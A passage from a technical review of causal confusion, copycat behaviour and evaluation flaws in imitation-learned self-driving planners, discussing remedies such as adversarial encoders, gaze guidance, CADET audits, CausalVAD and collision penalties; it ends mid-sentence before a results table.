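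A policy needs the car's speed to decide whether to accelerate or brake, so Codevilla and colleagues kept the speed input and trained the network to also estimate speed from the camera image. This encourages the network to learn visual cues that go with speed, such as free road ahead or the colour of a traffic light. In the new town and weather, success rose from 66% to 90% on empty roads and from 13% to 24% in dense traffic, but only from 54% to 56% in regular traffic. Some cars still got stuck, which is not surprising, as the network could still use the speed input directly.

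### The copycat problem

A policy can copy the driver's last action even if it isn't given the speed or the past path. A single image doesn't show how fast other cars are moving, so engineers may supply several recent frames, but even two frames reveal what the car itself was doing. Wen and colleagues called the result the copycat problem and expected it wherever the driver's actions change slowly and the policy can work out past actions from its input, both of which are true of driving. In a recording of a driver waiting for a light to turn green, a policy that always repeats the driver's previous action makes only one mistake, when the driver moves off, but on the road it would keep repeating its own stop and never start moving.

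They measured copying in six simulated robots by training a small network to guess each action from the nine before it. The clone's actions were easier to guess than the expert's in every case, and on Hopper the error was about an eighth as large. More repetitive clones tended to perform worse. One two-legged walker fell over because its right knee kept repeating the same movement. Some clones controlling HalfCheetah, a simulated runner, never started moving, much like the cars in CARLA.

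Their remedy is a contest between networks. An encoder compresses the recent frames into a summary e_t, from which the policy chooses the action a_t. An opponent tries to guess the previous action from the same summary, and training penalises the encoder when the opponent succeeds. Removing everything about the previous action would go too far, because during steady braking the previous action and the right action are the same. The opponent therefore gets a_t for free. Formally, the encoder tries to maximise

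H(a_(t−1) | e_t, a_t)

which is the opponent's remaining uncertainty about the previous action when it knows both the summary and the current action. The encoder then has no reason to remove anything that a_t would reveal anyway.

With a further penalty on the amount of information in the summary, the score on Hopper rose from 293 to 1,086, compared with 1,780 for the expert. On the two-legged walker it rose from 592 to 1,296, compared with 2,428 for the expert. On a humanoid robot it rose only from 565 to 671, compared with 4,963. Deleting past observations at random, as in ChauffeurNet, scored below ordinary cloning on five of the six robots. Wen and colleagues suggest that random deletion works when the misleading information is in a single input, but not when it is spread over whole frames.

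Prediction error can be a poor guide to performance. On Hopper, the version with only the opponent had more than ten times the error of ordinary cloning when predicting the expert's held-out actions, yet it earned more than twice the reward. However, none of these experiments involved driving, and the improvement with camera images was not yet significant.

### What newer methods achieve

These remedies are several years old, and driving models have changed a great deal since. Recent work addresses causal confusion in other ways, mostly by adding information about what the driver was responding to.

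For *GABRIL*, Banayeeanzade, Bahrani and colleagues (2025) recorded where people looked while they played Atari games and drove in CARLA. During training, a penalty pushes the network's internal activity towards the parts of the image that the person looked at. The finished policy needs no eye tracker. Across 15 games, the method beat ordinary cloning by 13% on average, and by 27% when the screen also showed the previous action. In the game Q*bert, showing the previous action cut the clone's score from 8,646 to 3,597, and gaze data raised it only to 5,840.

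Banayeeanzade and colleagues chose ten driving tasks that seemed especially prone to causal confusion. Their gaze-based method raised the driving score by 8.2% on familiar routes and 8.5% on new ones. Gaze data is well suited to stopping a network from relying on a dashboard light, because drivers rarely look at the light when deciding to brake. It helps much less against copying, because the network can work out the driver's last action from how the scene moves, even when the driver is looking at the relevant car. The researchers acknowledge that their method is not designed for this copycat problem.

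In *Prioritizing Perception-Guided Self-Supervision*, Huang, Qu and colleagues (2025) attribute the problem to the training target rather than the input. They argue that human paths vary slightly for reasons that no sensor records, and that a network trained to reproduce these variations will associate them with irrelevant features of the scene. Their planner learns largely from the system's own perception. When a point on the human path lies near the centre of the lane, they replace it with the lane centre. The planner also learns to choose the correct lane, and it is penalised when its planned path overlaps the predicted position of another road user.

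On Bench2Drive, a set of short CARLA routes, this planner achieved a driving score of 78.08 and completed 48.64% of routes successfully. VAD-Base, the older planner on which Huang and colleagues modelled their design, scored 42.35 and completed 15%. The cleaner comparison is with their own network trained by imitation alone. On merging and overtaking, that network succeeded 14.9% of the time, compared with 54.2% for the planner and 33.4% for a version trained with no imitation loss. The training target therefore matters a lot. These results don't show that the planner copies less, because Huang and colleagues did not measure its reliance on past motion, and better lane-keeping and collision avoidance would raise the score even if it copied just as much.

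Bench2Drive scores also need careful interpretation because the benchmark's default controller can replace a planner's steering with steering towards the next point on the route, according to *Comfortably Stuck* (2026). With this override turned off, the planner UniAD's score fell from 53.42 to 19.76 on one set of routes, while VAD's hardly changed.

Nvidia's *Alpamayo-R1* (2025) describes a driving model that writes a short explanation before it plans a path. People and automatic tools labelled recorded scenes with a "Chain of Causation", which links each driving decision to its causes. The model first learns to reproduce these explanations. Reinforcement learning then rewards good reasoning, good paths and agreement between the two.

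The labels give a reason for the driver's action, which ordinary recordings lack, though that reason is somebody's later judgement. The model can also still learn to copy the car's past motion. According to *Pruning Autonomous Driving VLAs* (2026), it receives the car's own recent motion as input, and the part that produces the path can use that input directly as well as the explanation. The model could output "slowing for the cyclist" but take its deceleration from the past path. Rewarding agreement between the explanation and the path would not detect this, because the two would agree. *Teaching VLMs What to Say, Not How to Reason* (2026) makes a similar point about driving models built on language models in general, saying it is unclear whether their gains come from causal reasoning or from new shortcuts through language.

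Copying remains a problem. *BPP* (2026) notes that most high-performing robot policies still use only the current observation, because adding history often hurts performance. *Not All History Helps* (2026) deals with planners that receive their own previous plan as input. An old plan is least reliable when the car brakes, stops or restarts, so the proposed planner learns how much weight to give it at each moment.

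*Driving World Models Move the Camera, Not the Scene* (2026) reports a direct test on two networks that generate video of the road ahead for a given plan. The test kept the plan the same but played the preceding video at half speed or one and a half times normal speed. In one network, DrivingWorld, the length of the generated camera path changed by about a third, although it should not have changed. The other network, Epona, was unaffected by the altered history, so copying is not inevitable.

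According to *Deploying Embodied Model with Online Residual Imitation* (2026), each form of the problem has needed its own fix, and nobody has shown that a fix for one form works on another. The general remedy is still to keep asking an expert what to do, as DAgger does, which is expensive.

### Confounding or feedback?

Spencer and colleagues agree that these failures occur but reject the causal explanation. They attribute the failures to feedback, in which a policy's output becomes part of its next input. Suppose a car brakes by mistake as it approaches a yellow light. Its next input shows that it has just braked, which in the training data nearly always came before more braking. So it brakes again, and each repetition makes the next more likely. They also point out that smooth driving often requires some dependence on past actions. A method that treats the previous action only as a source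 of error may therefore remove useful information.

As evidence, Spencer and colleagues report that ordinary cloning does well on the standard test problems. With 25 demonstrations, it scored −107.8 on MountainCar, where the expert scored −99.6, and 3,258 on Hopper, where the expert scored 3,554. They also say that better optimisation and different networks gave reasonable results when they repeated experiments in which others, including de Haan and colleagues, had reported weak cloning. The published scores appear to be for the standard tasks without the previous action as an extra input, so they don't show how well cloning does with that input. De Haan and colleagues' own results on this are mixed. Some of their policies caught up with more demonstrations, as Spencer and colleagues would predict, but others did not within the amounts tried.

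The feedback account leads to different remedies. If the network can represent the driver's behaviour exactly, the answer is more data and a bigger network. If it can't, but the recorded drivers at least occasionally visited every situation that the policy will get into, Spencer and colleagues propose running the policy in a simulator and reweighting the recorded moments:

weight of situation s = P(policy reaches s) / P(driver reaches s)

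Reweighting gives more weight to moments that are rare for drivers but common for the policy, such as standing still at a green light. If the weights are accurate, the worst-case error grows in proportion to the length of the drive rather than to its square. If the policy reaches situations that no driver visited, reweighting is not enough and the policy needs an expert's advice. The paper has no experiment in which reweighting improves a policy, because cloning left too little room for improvement on the benchmarks.

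A stopped car shows how a hidden confounder would differ from feedback. If the driver is waiting for a traffic light that the camera can see, the recordings contain the reason for moving off. Starts are rare, but nearly all of them follow a change to green, so a large enough network with enough data can learn the rule. If the driver is instead waiting for a gap in traffic that is out of view, and starts in, say, one of every 300 stationary moments, the probability of starting is 1/300 whatever the image shows. A policy that picks the likelier action will then never move, however many hours of recordings it gets. Feedback can also leave a car stopped, so watching the car doesn't show which problem it has.

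Spencer and colleagues agree that a hidden confounder would do lasting damage. Their feedback account seems right for the experiments they examined, but it is less clear whether it holds for real driving. Codevilla and colleagues found that more data led to more stalling. This is weaker evidence against the feedback account than it looks, because all the extra hours came from the same town and the same four kinds of weather, and so added little variety. The expert in that study was also a program that knew the exact position of every vehicle and pedestrian, while the policy had one forward-facing camera, so feedback and a hidden confounder could both have contributed to the stalling.

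An experiment could separate them by setting the cue by hand. Put drivers in a simulator, record them normally, and then repeat the drives with the dashboard light switching on and off at random. For scenes that look the same to the policy's camera, compare

P(brake | scene, light on) with P(brake | scene, do(light on))

If drivers brake equally often in both cases, the camera has captured their reasons for braking. Any failure of the trained policy then comes from limited data, a limited network or feedback, and Spencer and colleagues' remedies are the ones to try. If drivers brake more often in the first case, the light carried information about something the camera missed, and the policy needs another sensor. To test the stopped-car case, the experimenters would place drivers in the same scene at randomly chosen speeds. The comparison only works for scenes that appear in the normal recordings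 both with and without the cue, so it would take a lot of driving.

Researchers could run a cheaper version of the experiment without human drivers by training the same student on increasing amounts of CARLA data from two programmed experts. One expert would react only to what the student's camera shows, and the other would also react to hidden traffic. If feedback and limited data cause the stalling, it should fade under the first expert as the data become larger and more varied. If it persists only under the second, the hidden traffic is the cause.

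## Testing what a planner relies on

Engineers can test a trained planner by deleting or altering any part of its input, running the network again and measuring how far the planned path moves. This is faster and cheaper than setting a cue by hand in front of real drivers. The test shows which inputs the planner uses, but not whether it should use them. To judge that, researchers have had to use something from outside the planner, such as human judgement or a rule of physics.

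### Removing the cameras

For years, researchers mostly compared learned planners on nuScenes, a set of 1,000 short scenes recorded mainly in Boston and Singapore. The usual test is open-loop, which means the car never follows the planner's output. The planner receives recorded sensor data and outputs a path for the next three seconds. Its error is the average distance in metres between that path and the one the human driver took. Its collision rate is the share of planned paths that run into another road user.

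Zhai, Feng and colleagues (2023), in *Rethinking the Open-Loop Evaluation of End-to-End Autonomous Driving in nuScenes*, ran this test on a small network without cameras or lidar. Their AD-MLP receives 21 numbers. Eighteen describe the car's speed, acceleration and recent path (its ego status), and the other three encode a command to turn left, go straight or turn right. Its average error was 0.29 m, compared with published figures of 0.37 m for VAD and 1.03 m for UniAD, which both use cameras. VAD had a slightly lower collision rate (0.14% against 0.19%), a difference of two or three of the 4,819 test samples. Zhai and colleagues called their network an impractical toy and attributed its low error to flaws in the test.

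Li, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Is Ego Status All You Need for Open-Loop End-to-End Autonomous Driving?*, repeated the comparison with the same scoring code for every planner. They also removed the recent path from the network's inputs, because a human driver had produced it, and called the resulting network Ego-MLP. Their third measure is how often a planned path crosses the edge of the road.

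| Planner | Cameras | Ego status | Error (m) | Collisions (%) | Crosses road edge (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight on at current speed | no | yes | 0.83 | 1.08 | 8.62 |
| Ego-MLP | no | yes | 0.35 | 0.37 | 2.93 |
| VAD | yes | yes | 0.37 | 0.33 | 2.47 |
| UniAD | yes | yes | 0.46 | 0.37 | 1.59 |
| VAD | yes | no | 1.25 | 1.09 | 3.82 |
| UniAD | yes | no | 1.03 | 0.77 | 1.93 |

On the first two measures, the camera-based planners match the blind one only if they also receive ego status. This is partly because 73.9% of nuScenes is straight driving, where carrying on as before is nearly always right.

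The inputs also contain some of the driver's decisions. With only the recent path, AD-MLP's error was 0.97 m. The error fell to 0.49 m with acceleration added, 0.35 m with speed, and 0.29 m with the command. Acceleration probably helps so much because it lets the network copy how the driver is already accelerating or braking. The command contains part of the answer because it is set to "turn left" if the recorded car moved more than two metres to the left over the *next* three seconds.

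None of this shows which input a planner relies on when it has both kinds, so Li and colleagues altered the inputs of a trained VAD. When they blanked every camera image, its object detection failed completely, but its planning error rose only from 0.37 to 0.46 m. When they left the images unchanged and set the speed input to zero, the error rose to 6.16 m. When they set the speed to an unrealistic 100 metres per second, the errors one, two and three seconds ahead were 113, 206 and 306 m, close to the speed multiplied by the time.

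The speed test is weaker evidence against the planner than the blank-camera test. A car's speed determines where it will be in three seconds, so any sensible planner should use the speed and will make errors if it is given a false one. Blanking the cameras barely changed VAD's average error, but this could be because the test was easy, since cameras add little on a straight road. Other measures suggest that VAD did make some use of its cameras. Without them, its collision rate rose from 0.33% to 0.54%, and the rate at which its paths crossed the road edge rose from 2.47% to 3.71%.

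The road-edge measure is also flawed, because a planner can score well by barely moving. When VAD's speed input was zero, it planned to stay almost where it was, and its crossing rate fell to 1.23%. UniAD has an optional final step that bends the path away from other road users, which lowered its collision rate from 0.62% to 0.51% but raised its crossing rate from 1.72% to 7.83%.

### Harder tests

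The benchmark in *NAVSIM* (2024) leaves out the easy scenes. It drops any scene in which holding the current speed and direction would already score more than 80%, as well as scenes where the human driver's own path scores less than that. This cut the score of the hold-everything rule from 79% to 22%. The turn command comes from the map instead of the driver's future path. A simple simulation then moves the car along its planned path for four seconds, while everyone else moves as they did in the recording, and computes

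score = NC × DAC × (5·TTC + 5·EP + 2·C) / 12

NC is 0 if the car causes a collision with another road user, and DAC is 0 if it leaves the road, so either mistake makes the whole score 0. The other terms raise the score for a safe time margin to other vehicles (TTC), progress along the route (EP) and comfort (C).

A network given only ego status and the command scored 65.6 out of 100. Four planners with cameras, including UniAD, scored between 83.4 and 84.0, and the human drivers scored 94.8. Camera input therefore added about 18 points on this test, though 65.6 is still high for a planner without a view of the road. One of the four, TransFuser, scored 81.8 when retrained without speed and acceleration, compared with 83.3 to 84.4 with them, so it did not depend heavily on ego status.

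In a closed-loop test the policy drives, so its actions affect what it meets next. AD-MLP fails badly on Bench2Drive, a closed-loop benchmark, with a driving score of 18.05 and no route completed successfully, according to *Collision-Aware Vision-Language Learning for End-to-End Driving with Multimodal Infraction Datasets* (2026). *VECTOR-Drive* (2026) reports that AD-MLP scored zero for merging, overtaking, braking and giving way.

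An open-loop test can also reveal AD-MLP's poor driving if the scenes are varied enough. *ReAL-AD* (2025) reports that AD-MLP's open-loop error on Bench2Drive's own recordings was 3.39 m, more than ten times its error on nuScenes. *DriveE2E* (2025) reports that AD-MLP had both the largest open-loop error and the worst closed-loop driving on another benchmark. So the weakness of the nuScenes results seems to come at least as much from the scenes as from the open-loop method.

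A car that ignores its sensors can also score misleadingly well in closed-loop tests. *Comfortably Stuck* describes a baseline that uses no sensor data, drives at a constant 5 metres per second and steers towards the next point on the route. On a ten-route subset of Bench2Drive, it scored 48.57, within five points of both UniAD and VAD under the default settings. It successfully completed two routes, compared with three for UniAD and VAD. The route points show where the road goes, which is much of what the baseline would otherwise need cameras for.

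Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?*, compared published results across these tests. Among seven planners, the nuScenes-style error had no significant correlation with the Bench2Drive score. UniAD had the smallest error but the second-lowest driving score. Among eight planners with NAVSIM scores, the NAVSIM and Bench2Drive rankings agreed closely (rank correlation 0.90). The main exception was SafeDrive, which ranked third on NAVSIM but fifth on Bench2Drive. Wang and colleagues attribute this to cautious driving that Bench2Drive penalises as too slow. The sample is small and the figures come from different papers, but NAVSIM scores predicted Bench2Drive scores much better than the nuScenes-style error did.

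Newer benchmarks test more of what earlier ones missed. NAVSIM's second version also scores whether the planner keeps its lane and obeys traffic lights, and HUGSIM redraws the camera images from reconstructions of real scenes as the car moves, according to *Do Better Visual Representations Always Lead to Better End-to-End Autonomous Driving?* (2026). *ManeuverFlow* (2026) uses WorldEngine, which has 288 high-risk scenes rebuilt from NAVSIM recordings and lets the planner react to the effects of its own driving. A planner that does well on these tests must be using its cameras, but it may still be responding to the wrong car when it slows down.

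### Removing other road users

*Causal Agents* (Roelofs, Sun and colleagues, 2022) deleted some road users from recorded scenes to test whether driving models respond to the right ones. The models were forecasting networks, which predict how a vehicle will move. Here the vehicle was the car that recorded the scene, so the task is close to planning.

The first step was to find out which road users could be deleted without changing the right answer. Five labellers looked at each 20-second recording from the Waymo Open Motion Dataset and marked everyone who influenced the recording car at any point. They were told to include doubtful cases, and one labeller's mark was enough to make a road user count as relevant. Even so, only 13% of road users did. These were 28 m away on average, compared with 49 m for all road users. The labellers often disagreed, and 24% of the relevant road users were marked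 by only one of them.

Each network outputs six possible paths, and its error is the average distance between the real path and the closest of the six. Deleting the supposedly irrelevant road users changed this error by an average of 25% to 38% of its original size, depending on the network. If those road users were irrelevant, the predictions should have stayed the same.

After the deletion, the average error of a network called MultiPath++ rose by only 5%, from 0.376 to 0.395 m, because falls in 43% of scenes largely cancelled out the rises in others. Ignoring direction, the error changed by 0.141 m on average, or 37.5% of the original. It changed very little in most scenes, but by more than a metre in a few, and by as much as eight metres in some. In one example, the network no longer predicted the right turn that the car made.

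Averaged over the networks, the change depended on who was missing:

| Deleted from the scene | Average change in error (m) |
|---|---|
| All relevant road users | 0.145 |
| The same number of irrelevant ones | 0.051 |
| All irrelevant road users | 0.131 |
| Everything stationary | 0.089 |

The networks distinguish between relevant and irrelevant road users, since deleting equal numbers of each had very different effects. Deleting every irrelevant road user usually removes most of the scene, and nearly empty streets may be rare in the training data. If they are, the change in the network's output comes from distribution shift rather than a spurious cue.

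Roelofs and colleagues find some evidence for both explanations. Networks that had overfitted their training data were more sensitive to the deletions, which suggests that they relied on spurious cues. Sensitivity also grew with the number of road users deleted, so the unfamiliarity of the edited scenes may be part of the cause. After some deletions the predicted paths broke the rules of the map, so the networks may have been using parked cars to locate the road, even though they also had the map. The 0.051 m figure is probably the fairest estimate of misplaced reliance, because those scenes still look ordinary.

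Training on scenes with some road users missing helps a little. When Roelofs and colleagues randomly dropped stationary road users during training, the typical change fell from 0.226 to 0.183 m, and predictions on unaltered scenes also improved. This doesn't show which explanation is right, because dropping road users would both weaken a spurious cue and make emptier streets more familiar.

### Adding a rule of physics

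Five people per scene is a lot of labour. CADET, the audit by Guo and colleagues, replaces the labellers with a physical rule and works on a finished planner without retraining it. Many planners keep an internal list of the objects they have detected, with a position, speed, type and confidence for each. CADET blanks out one object at a time and measures how far the planned path moves:

r_i = size of the change in the path when object i is missing

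I_i = r_i / (the largest r in that frame)

I_i is the object's influence, from 0 to 1. By itself it can't separate a good reason for braking from a bad one, because the planner may respond strongly to both. CADET therefore also estimates whether the object could physically affect the car:

ρ_i = c_i × max(π_i, τ_i) × ω_i

Here c_i is the detector's confidence, and π_i is how far the object, or its forecast movement, overlaps with the car's path ahead. τ_i approaches 1 as a collision gets closer in time and is 0 if no collision is coming. ω_i is a weight for the type of object, with more for pedestrians and cyclists. None of these depends on how drivers behaved in the training data. The suspicion score combines the two:

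PCR_i = I_i × (1 − ρ_i) × (1 + λσ_i)

σ_i measures how much the object's influence varies between environments, such as sun and rain, and λ sets how much that counts. An object with ρ of 0.6 or more automatically gets a score of 0, so that the audit never flags something that is plainly in the way. CADET flags anything that scores above 0.5.

Real recordings don't come with a list of the planner's bad habits, so Guo and colleagues built 400 artificial scenes and a mock planner with two habits of their own design. It brakes for mailboxes in all conditions, and for billboards only in sunshine. It also brakes for real hazards, with extra caution for pedestrians at night and for vehicles cutting in when it rains. Leaving out the σ term, the average values work out as follows:

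| Object | Influence I | Relevance ρ | I × (1 − ρ) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vehicle ahead or cutting in | 0.76 | 0.78 | 0.17, set to 0 |
| Pedestrian | 0.74 | 0.82 | 0.13, set to 0 |
| Tree | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Mailbox | 0.84 | 0.06 | 0.79 |
| Billboard | 0.25 | 0.00 | 0.25 |

The mailbox's influence is well above the threshold. The billboard's average influence is low because the planner ignores billboards in two thirds of the scenes. In the remaining third, the sunny scenes, its influence must therefore be roughly 0.75, which is high enough to flag.

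### Why a steady cue can still be spurious

A popular way to look for spurious cues is to test for invariance. The idea is that a real cause has the same effect everywhere, while a coincidence in the data will probably hold only in some places or weather conditions. An object is suspect if its influence changes between environments.

On the mock planner, the test catches the billboard, which matters only in sunshine, but misses the mailbox, because the planner brakes for mailboxes everywhere. It also wrongly flags pedestrians and vehicles cutting in, whose influence changes with the conditions for good reasons. If mailboxes accompany braking in every recorded environment, comparing environments cannot show that they don't cause it.

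Guo and colleagues compared CADET with this test and with each of CADET's two components. Precision is the share of flagged objects that were spurious, recall is the share of spurious objects that the method flagged, and F1 combines them as 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

| Method | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Influence only | 0.34 | 0.92 | 0.50 |
| Physics only | 0.19 | 0.91 | 0.31 |
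| Invariance only | 0.11 | 0.20 | 0.14 |
| CADET | 0.95 | 0.89 | 0.92 |

A test based only on an object's influence on the planner wrongly flags real hazards, and one based only on physics wrongly flags every tree. Combining the two removes most of both kinds of error. The combined test's F1 score stayed at 0.90 or above when Guo and colleagues added noise to the positions, speeds and confidence values.

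The test suits the method very well, though, because both of the planner's unwanted responses involve stationary objects beside the road, which the physical rule scores near zero. The method would miss a planner that braked harder for red cars than for blue ones, since the car ahead is physically relevant whatever its colour. On a mock planner with weaker unwanted responses, the F1 fell to 0.61. The σ term had no effect in these scenes because it needs repeated measurements of the same object in different environments. The evidence for it comes from a separate synthetic test in which Guo and colleagues assigned the values themselves.

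CADET can also blank out the flagged objects while the car is driving and plan again without them. To test this, Guo and colleagues inserted a new irrelevant object and measured how much the planned path moved. They didn't delete the existing irrelevant objects, because deleting objects that the filter has already blanked can't change the path. On a scale where 1 means that the path doesn't move at all, stability rose from 0.82 to 0.97. A crude filter that blanked every object of low physical relevance reached 0.99, but it removed 67% of all objects, compared with 13% for CADET.

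### The audit of a real planner

Guo and colleagues then audited SparseDrive, a public planner trained on real recordings. They used 81 frames from nuScenes, with 4,016 detected objects. Deleting a physically relevant object changed the planned path by 0.046 on average, on a relative scale, compared with 0.005 for an irrelevant one. The ratio is about 9.5 before rounding, so SparseDrive mostly responds to relevant objects. However, deleting the most influential irrelevant object in each frame changed the path by 0.048 on average, about as much as deleting an average relevant one.

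That last comparison compares a maximum with an average. Each frame has about 50 objects, most of them irrelevant, and the largest of several dozen values will be well above their mean even if the differences are mostly noise. It would be fairer to compare the most influential irrelevant object with the most influential relevant one. The sample is also very small. nuScenes has about 40 such frames per scene, so 81 frames equal about two short scenes.

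The influence formula divides by the largest change in the frame, so some object always gets an influence of 1. On an empty road lined with parked cars, that object will be one of the parked cars, and CADET may flag it even if deleting it moves the path by only a centimetre.

Blanking the flagged objects raised SparseDrive's error from 0.89 to 0.96 m and its collision rate from zero to 0.08%. Guo and colleagues take the small size of these changes as evidence that the usual error cannot detect what a planner relies on, and the experiments with blank cameras support that conclusion. But both measures did get slightly worse, which would also happen if some of the flagged objects carried useful information, as the wipers did about rain.

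Deleting objects one at a time can also miss real causes. Roelofs and colleagues give the example of two pedestrians blocking the road. Deleting either one changes nothing, because the other still blocks the road, so this test would rate both as unimportant. Guo and colleagues plan to extend their audit to groups of objects, mainly to catch cases where a planner wrongly relies on many objects, but only slightly on each.

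### The van at the kerb

Suppose a child is standing behind a van parked outside a school. Careful drivers slow as they approach the van, and a planner trained on their driving may learn to do the same. The van isn't moving and is outside the car's path, so π and τ are both 0, and so is ρ. If the van's influence is 0.8, its score is 0.8 × (1 − 0) = 0.8, almost the same as the mailbox's. CADET would flag the van, and with automatic blanking on, the car would plan as if the van weren't there.

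The van is a real cause of the driver's caution by the test of intervention. If somebody moved it, the driver could see the pavement clearly and would either see the child or have no reason to slow down. The physical rule misses this because it tests only whether the object itself could end up in the car's path. The protection for plausible hazards doesn't help either, because it applies only to objects the detector has found, and the child isn't one of them. Guo and colleagues acknowledge that their rule covers only what the detector finds.

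An engineer who reviews a flagged van will probably see the reason for slowing down, so the mistake wastes a few minutes. But a car that automatically blanks out the van could hit the child. Until somebody has tested the rule on cases like this, CADET seems much better suited to auditing a planner than to correcting one on the road.

Researchers could extend the rule to give weight to anything that hides a place from which someone might step out. But somebody would have to think of each such exception, which was also a weakness of the old hand-written driving rules. To help find the exceptions, researchers could calculate ρ for every road user in the labelled Waymo recordings and look at those that people marked as relevant but the rule scores near zero.

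### Retraining instead of auditing

In *CausalVAD*, Tang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) try to remove the confounding during training. They start from VAD and look for confounders at three stages. In perception, pedestrians and pushchairs often appear together, so the network may identify a pedestrian partly by the pushchair. In prediction, the network gets its information about other vehicles and the map from the same overhead representation of the scene, which makes it hard to learn whether a vehicle is reacting to the traffic or to the road layout. In planning, other cars brake mostly at junctions, so the planner may learn to slow down at every junction, including empty ones, and may react too late to a car that brakes elsewhere.

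Nobody has recorded the "context" of a scene, which the backdoor formula needs, so Tang and colleagues use a stand-in:

1. Run an ordinary trained VAD over all the training data and save its internal descriptions of objects, map elements and moving road users.
2. Group similar descriptions together, giving 10 typical patterns for objects, 3 for the map and 6 for movement.
3. Train a new network from scratch with extra modules that estimate how much of each description these fixed patterns could account for, and subtract some of it.

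In the prediction and planning stages, the subtraction is

cleaned description = description − gate × (part explained by the patterns)

where the gate is a set of learned values between 0 and 1. The perception modules apply a similar correction to the scores that decide what type of object something is. Tang and colleagues compared the result with VAD-tiny, the smaller version of VAD on which they built it:

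| | VAD-tiny | CausalVAD |
|---|---|---|
| nuScenes error (m) | 0.74 | 0.54 |
| nuScenes error on turns (m) | 1.07 | 0.69 |
| nuScenes collisions (%) | 0.44 | 0.11 |
| nuScenes error with speed input at zero (m) | 6.94 | 4.80 |
| NAVSIM score | 80.5 | 87.2 |
| Bench2Drive driving score | 42.73 | 49.83 |
| Bench2Drive routes completed successfully (%) | 14.18 | 19.42 |

The improvement is consistent and adds only 6 milliseconds of computing time per frame. The nuScenes error is the least informative row. Tang and colleagues describe 0.54 m as the lowest in their comparison, but their own table lists another planner, ORION, at 0.34 m, and Ego-MLP reached 0.35 m without cameras in Li and colleagues' tests. The gains on turns, NAVSIM and Bench2Drive are more informative, although a success rate of 19% is still low.

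CausalVAD still depends heavily on the car's speed. Setting that input to zero multiplied its error by about nine, much as it did for VAD-tiny. CausalVAD's smaller absolute error may therefore reflect a better planner overall more than a weaker dependence on speed. The difference was much larger with the speed set to 100 metres per second, where the error was 6.01 m for CausalVAD and 18.31 m for VAD-tiny, so CausalVAD does seem more robust to wildly implausible values.

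It is less clear whether removing confounders produced the gains. Tang and colleagues call their method an approximation of the backdoor formula and do not claim to have proved that it isolates causes. The method assumes that a description is roughly the sum of a causal part and a spurious part. But the patterns are groups of ordinary descriptions, so they presumably contain real information about pedestrians and lanes as well as coincidences. The training loss is the same as VAD's, so the modules learn to subtract anything whose removal helps reproduce the recorded driving, whether or not it is spurious. Repeating the training with random patterns of the same size would show how much the choice of patterns matters.

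The patterns can also only describe context that left some trace in VAD's input, so they cannot make up for a missing sensor.

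## Training on driving that contains almost no crashes

Recordings of ordinary driving also lack some kinds of events, above all crashes. One reason is that crashes are rare. Peng, Guo and colleagues (2026) point out in *Human Behavior-Informed Crash Scenario Generation with Real-World Crash Priors* that even datasets of millions of trips contain very few. Developers also choose to record expert drivers because they want good driving to copy. ChauffeurNet, the early Waymo planner, learned from about 26 million examples, equal to 60 days of continuous driving. Bansal and colleagues report that these examples included no real collisions.

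A policy trained on such data gets few examples of late swerves or emergency stops, and none that show the outcome of a bad decision.

### How a risk disappears from the data

In this made-up example, a thousand drivers wait to turn across oncoming traffic, and each gets the same short gap. Some go and some wait for a longer one. Somebody then removes the trips that ended in a crash.

| | All trips | Crashes removed |
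|---|---|---|
| Drivers who went | 600 | 594 |
| Of these, crashed | 6 (1%) | 0 |
| Drivers who waited | 400 | 400 |
| Of these, crashed | 0 | 0 |

In the second column, going looks as safe as waiting and is quicker. Suppose going saves 10 seconds and a crash counts as a loss of 10,000 seconds. The true average for going is then 0.99 × 10 − 0.01 × 10,000, a loss of about 90 seconds, but the remaining trips show a gain of 10 seconds.

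Behaviour cloning would do no better with the complete data, because it ignores outcomes. It estimates that drivers go 60% of the time with the crashes included and 59.8% without them. If the policy always picks the more likely action, it goes every time and crashes in 10 of 1,000 attempts, compared with 6 for the human drivers. Adding crash recordings helps only if the training method treats crashes as bad.

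Removing crashes from the data creates selection bias, which differs from confounding because the distortion comes from which trips remain. It can also create false associations. Suppose that 10% of oncoming drivers are speeding, that only they cause crashes, and that drivers waiting to turn can't tell who is speeding. Of 600 drivers who turn, 60 (10%) meet a speeding driver. If six of them crash and those trips are removed, 54 of the remaining 594 (9.1%) met one. Among drivers who waited, the share stays at 10%, so drivers seem slightly better at judging speed than they were. With crashes this rare the effect is tiny, and losing the evidence that turning can lead to a crash matters far more.

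### Simulated disturbances and a collision penalty

Bansal and colleagues added a penalty for planned paths that overlap other road users:

collision penalty = average over the map of B(x, y) · O(x, y)

B is the network's estimate of the probability that its own car will cover a point, and O is 1 where the recording shows another road user and 0 elsewhere. With real recordings alone, this penalty soon stops having any effect, because the human path never overlaps another road user and the penalty is close to zero once the network roughly copies the human.

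The researchers therefore altered some of the recorded paths by shifting the midpoint up to half a metre in each direction, turning the car by up to 60 degrees, and fitting a smooth path back to the original end point. Some altered paths hit other road users or left the road, which provided errors for the penalties to correct. They gave these examples a tenth of the weight of real ones so that the network would not learn to drive off course.

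The researchers tested each version in 20 simulated variations of several situations. Plain cloning (with the car's past path hidden in half the examples) never recovered after starting off-centre on a bend. Adding disturbances to the training raised recovery to 50%, and the final model always recovered. Passing a parked car was harder, and versions trained with disturbances and penalties still hit it about half the time. The rate fell to 10% only when training also ignored the human path in a random half of the examples, so that only the penalties guided the network in those examples.

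The final model drove far better than plain cloning, although its open-loop error was larger. It was also too aggressive in some rare situations, such as overtaking a slow car. Bansal and colleagues expected such cases to need trial and error in simulation, perhaps with reinforcement learning.

### Adding a reward to imitation

Four years later, another Waymo-led team tried this on a large scale. Lu, Fu and colleagues (2022), in *Imitation Is Not Enough*, used more than 100,000 miles of expert driving in San Francisco, cut into 6.4 million training segments of ten seconds. Their policy maximises

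average total reward + λ · average of log π(a | s)

The first term comes from driving in simulation. The second is ordinary imitation, weighted by λ. The reward covers only safety. The car starts to lose points when it comes within a metre of another vehicle, up to 1 point at contact. It also starts to lose points when it comes within a metre of the road edge, up to 2 points if it is a metre outside. The car has to learn everything else, including comfort and traffic rules, from imitation.

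To find hard scenes, the team trained a classifier to predict whether an existing Waymo planner would crash or nearly crash if it drove a recorded segment in simulation. The classifier learned from 5,600 segments that human labellers had marked as bad and 80,000 that they had marked as fine. The team then ranked 4 million further segments by predicted difficulty. The table shows how often each method hit something or left the road, when trained on the hardest 10%:

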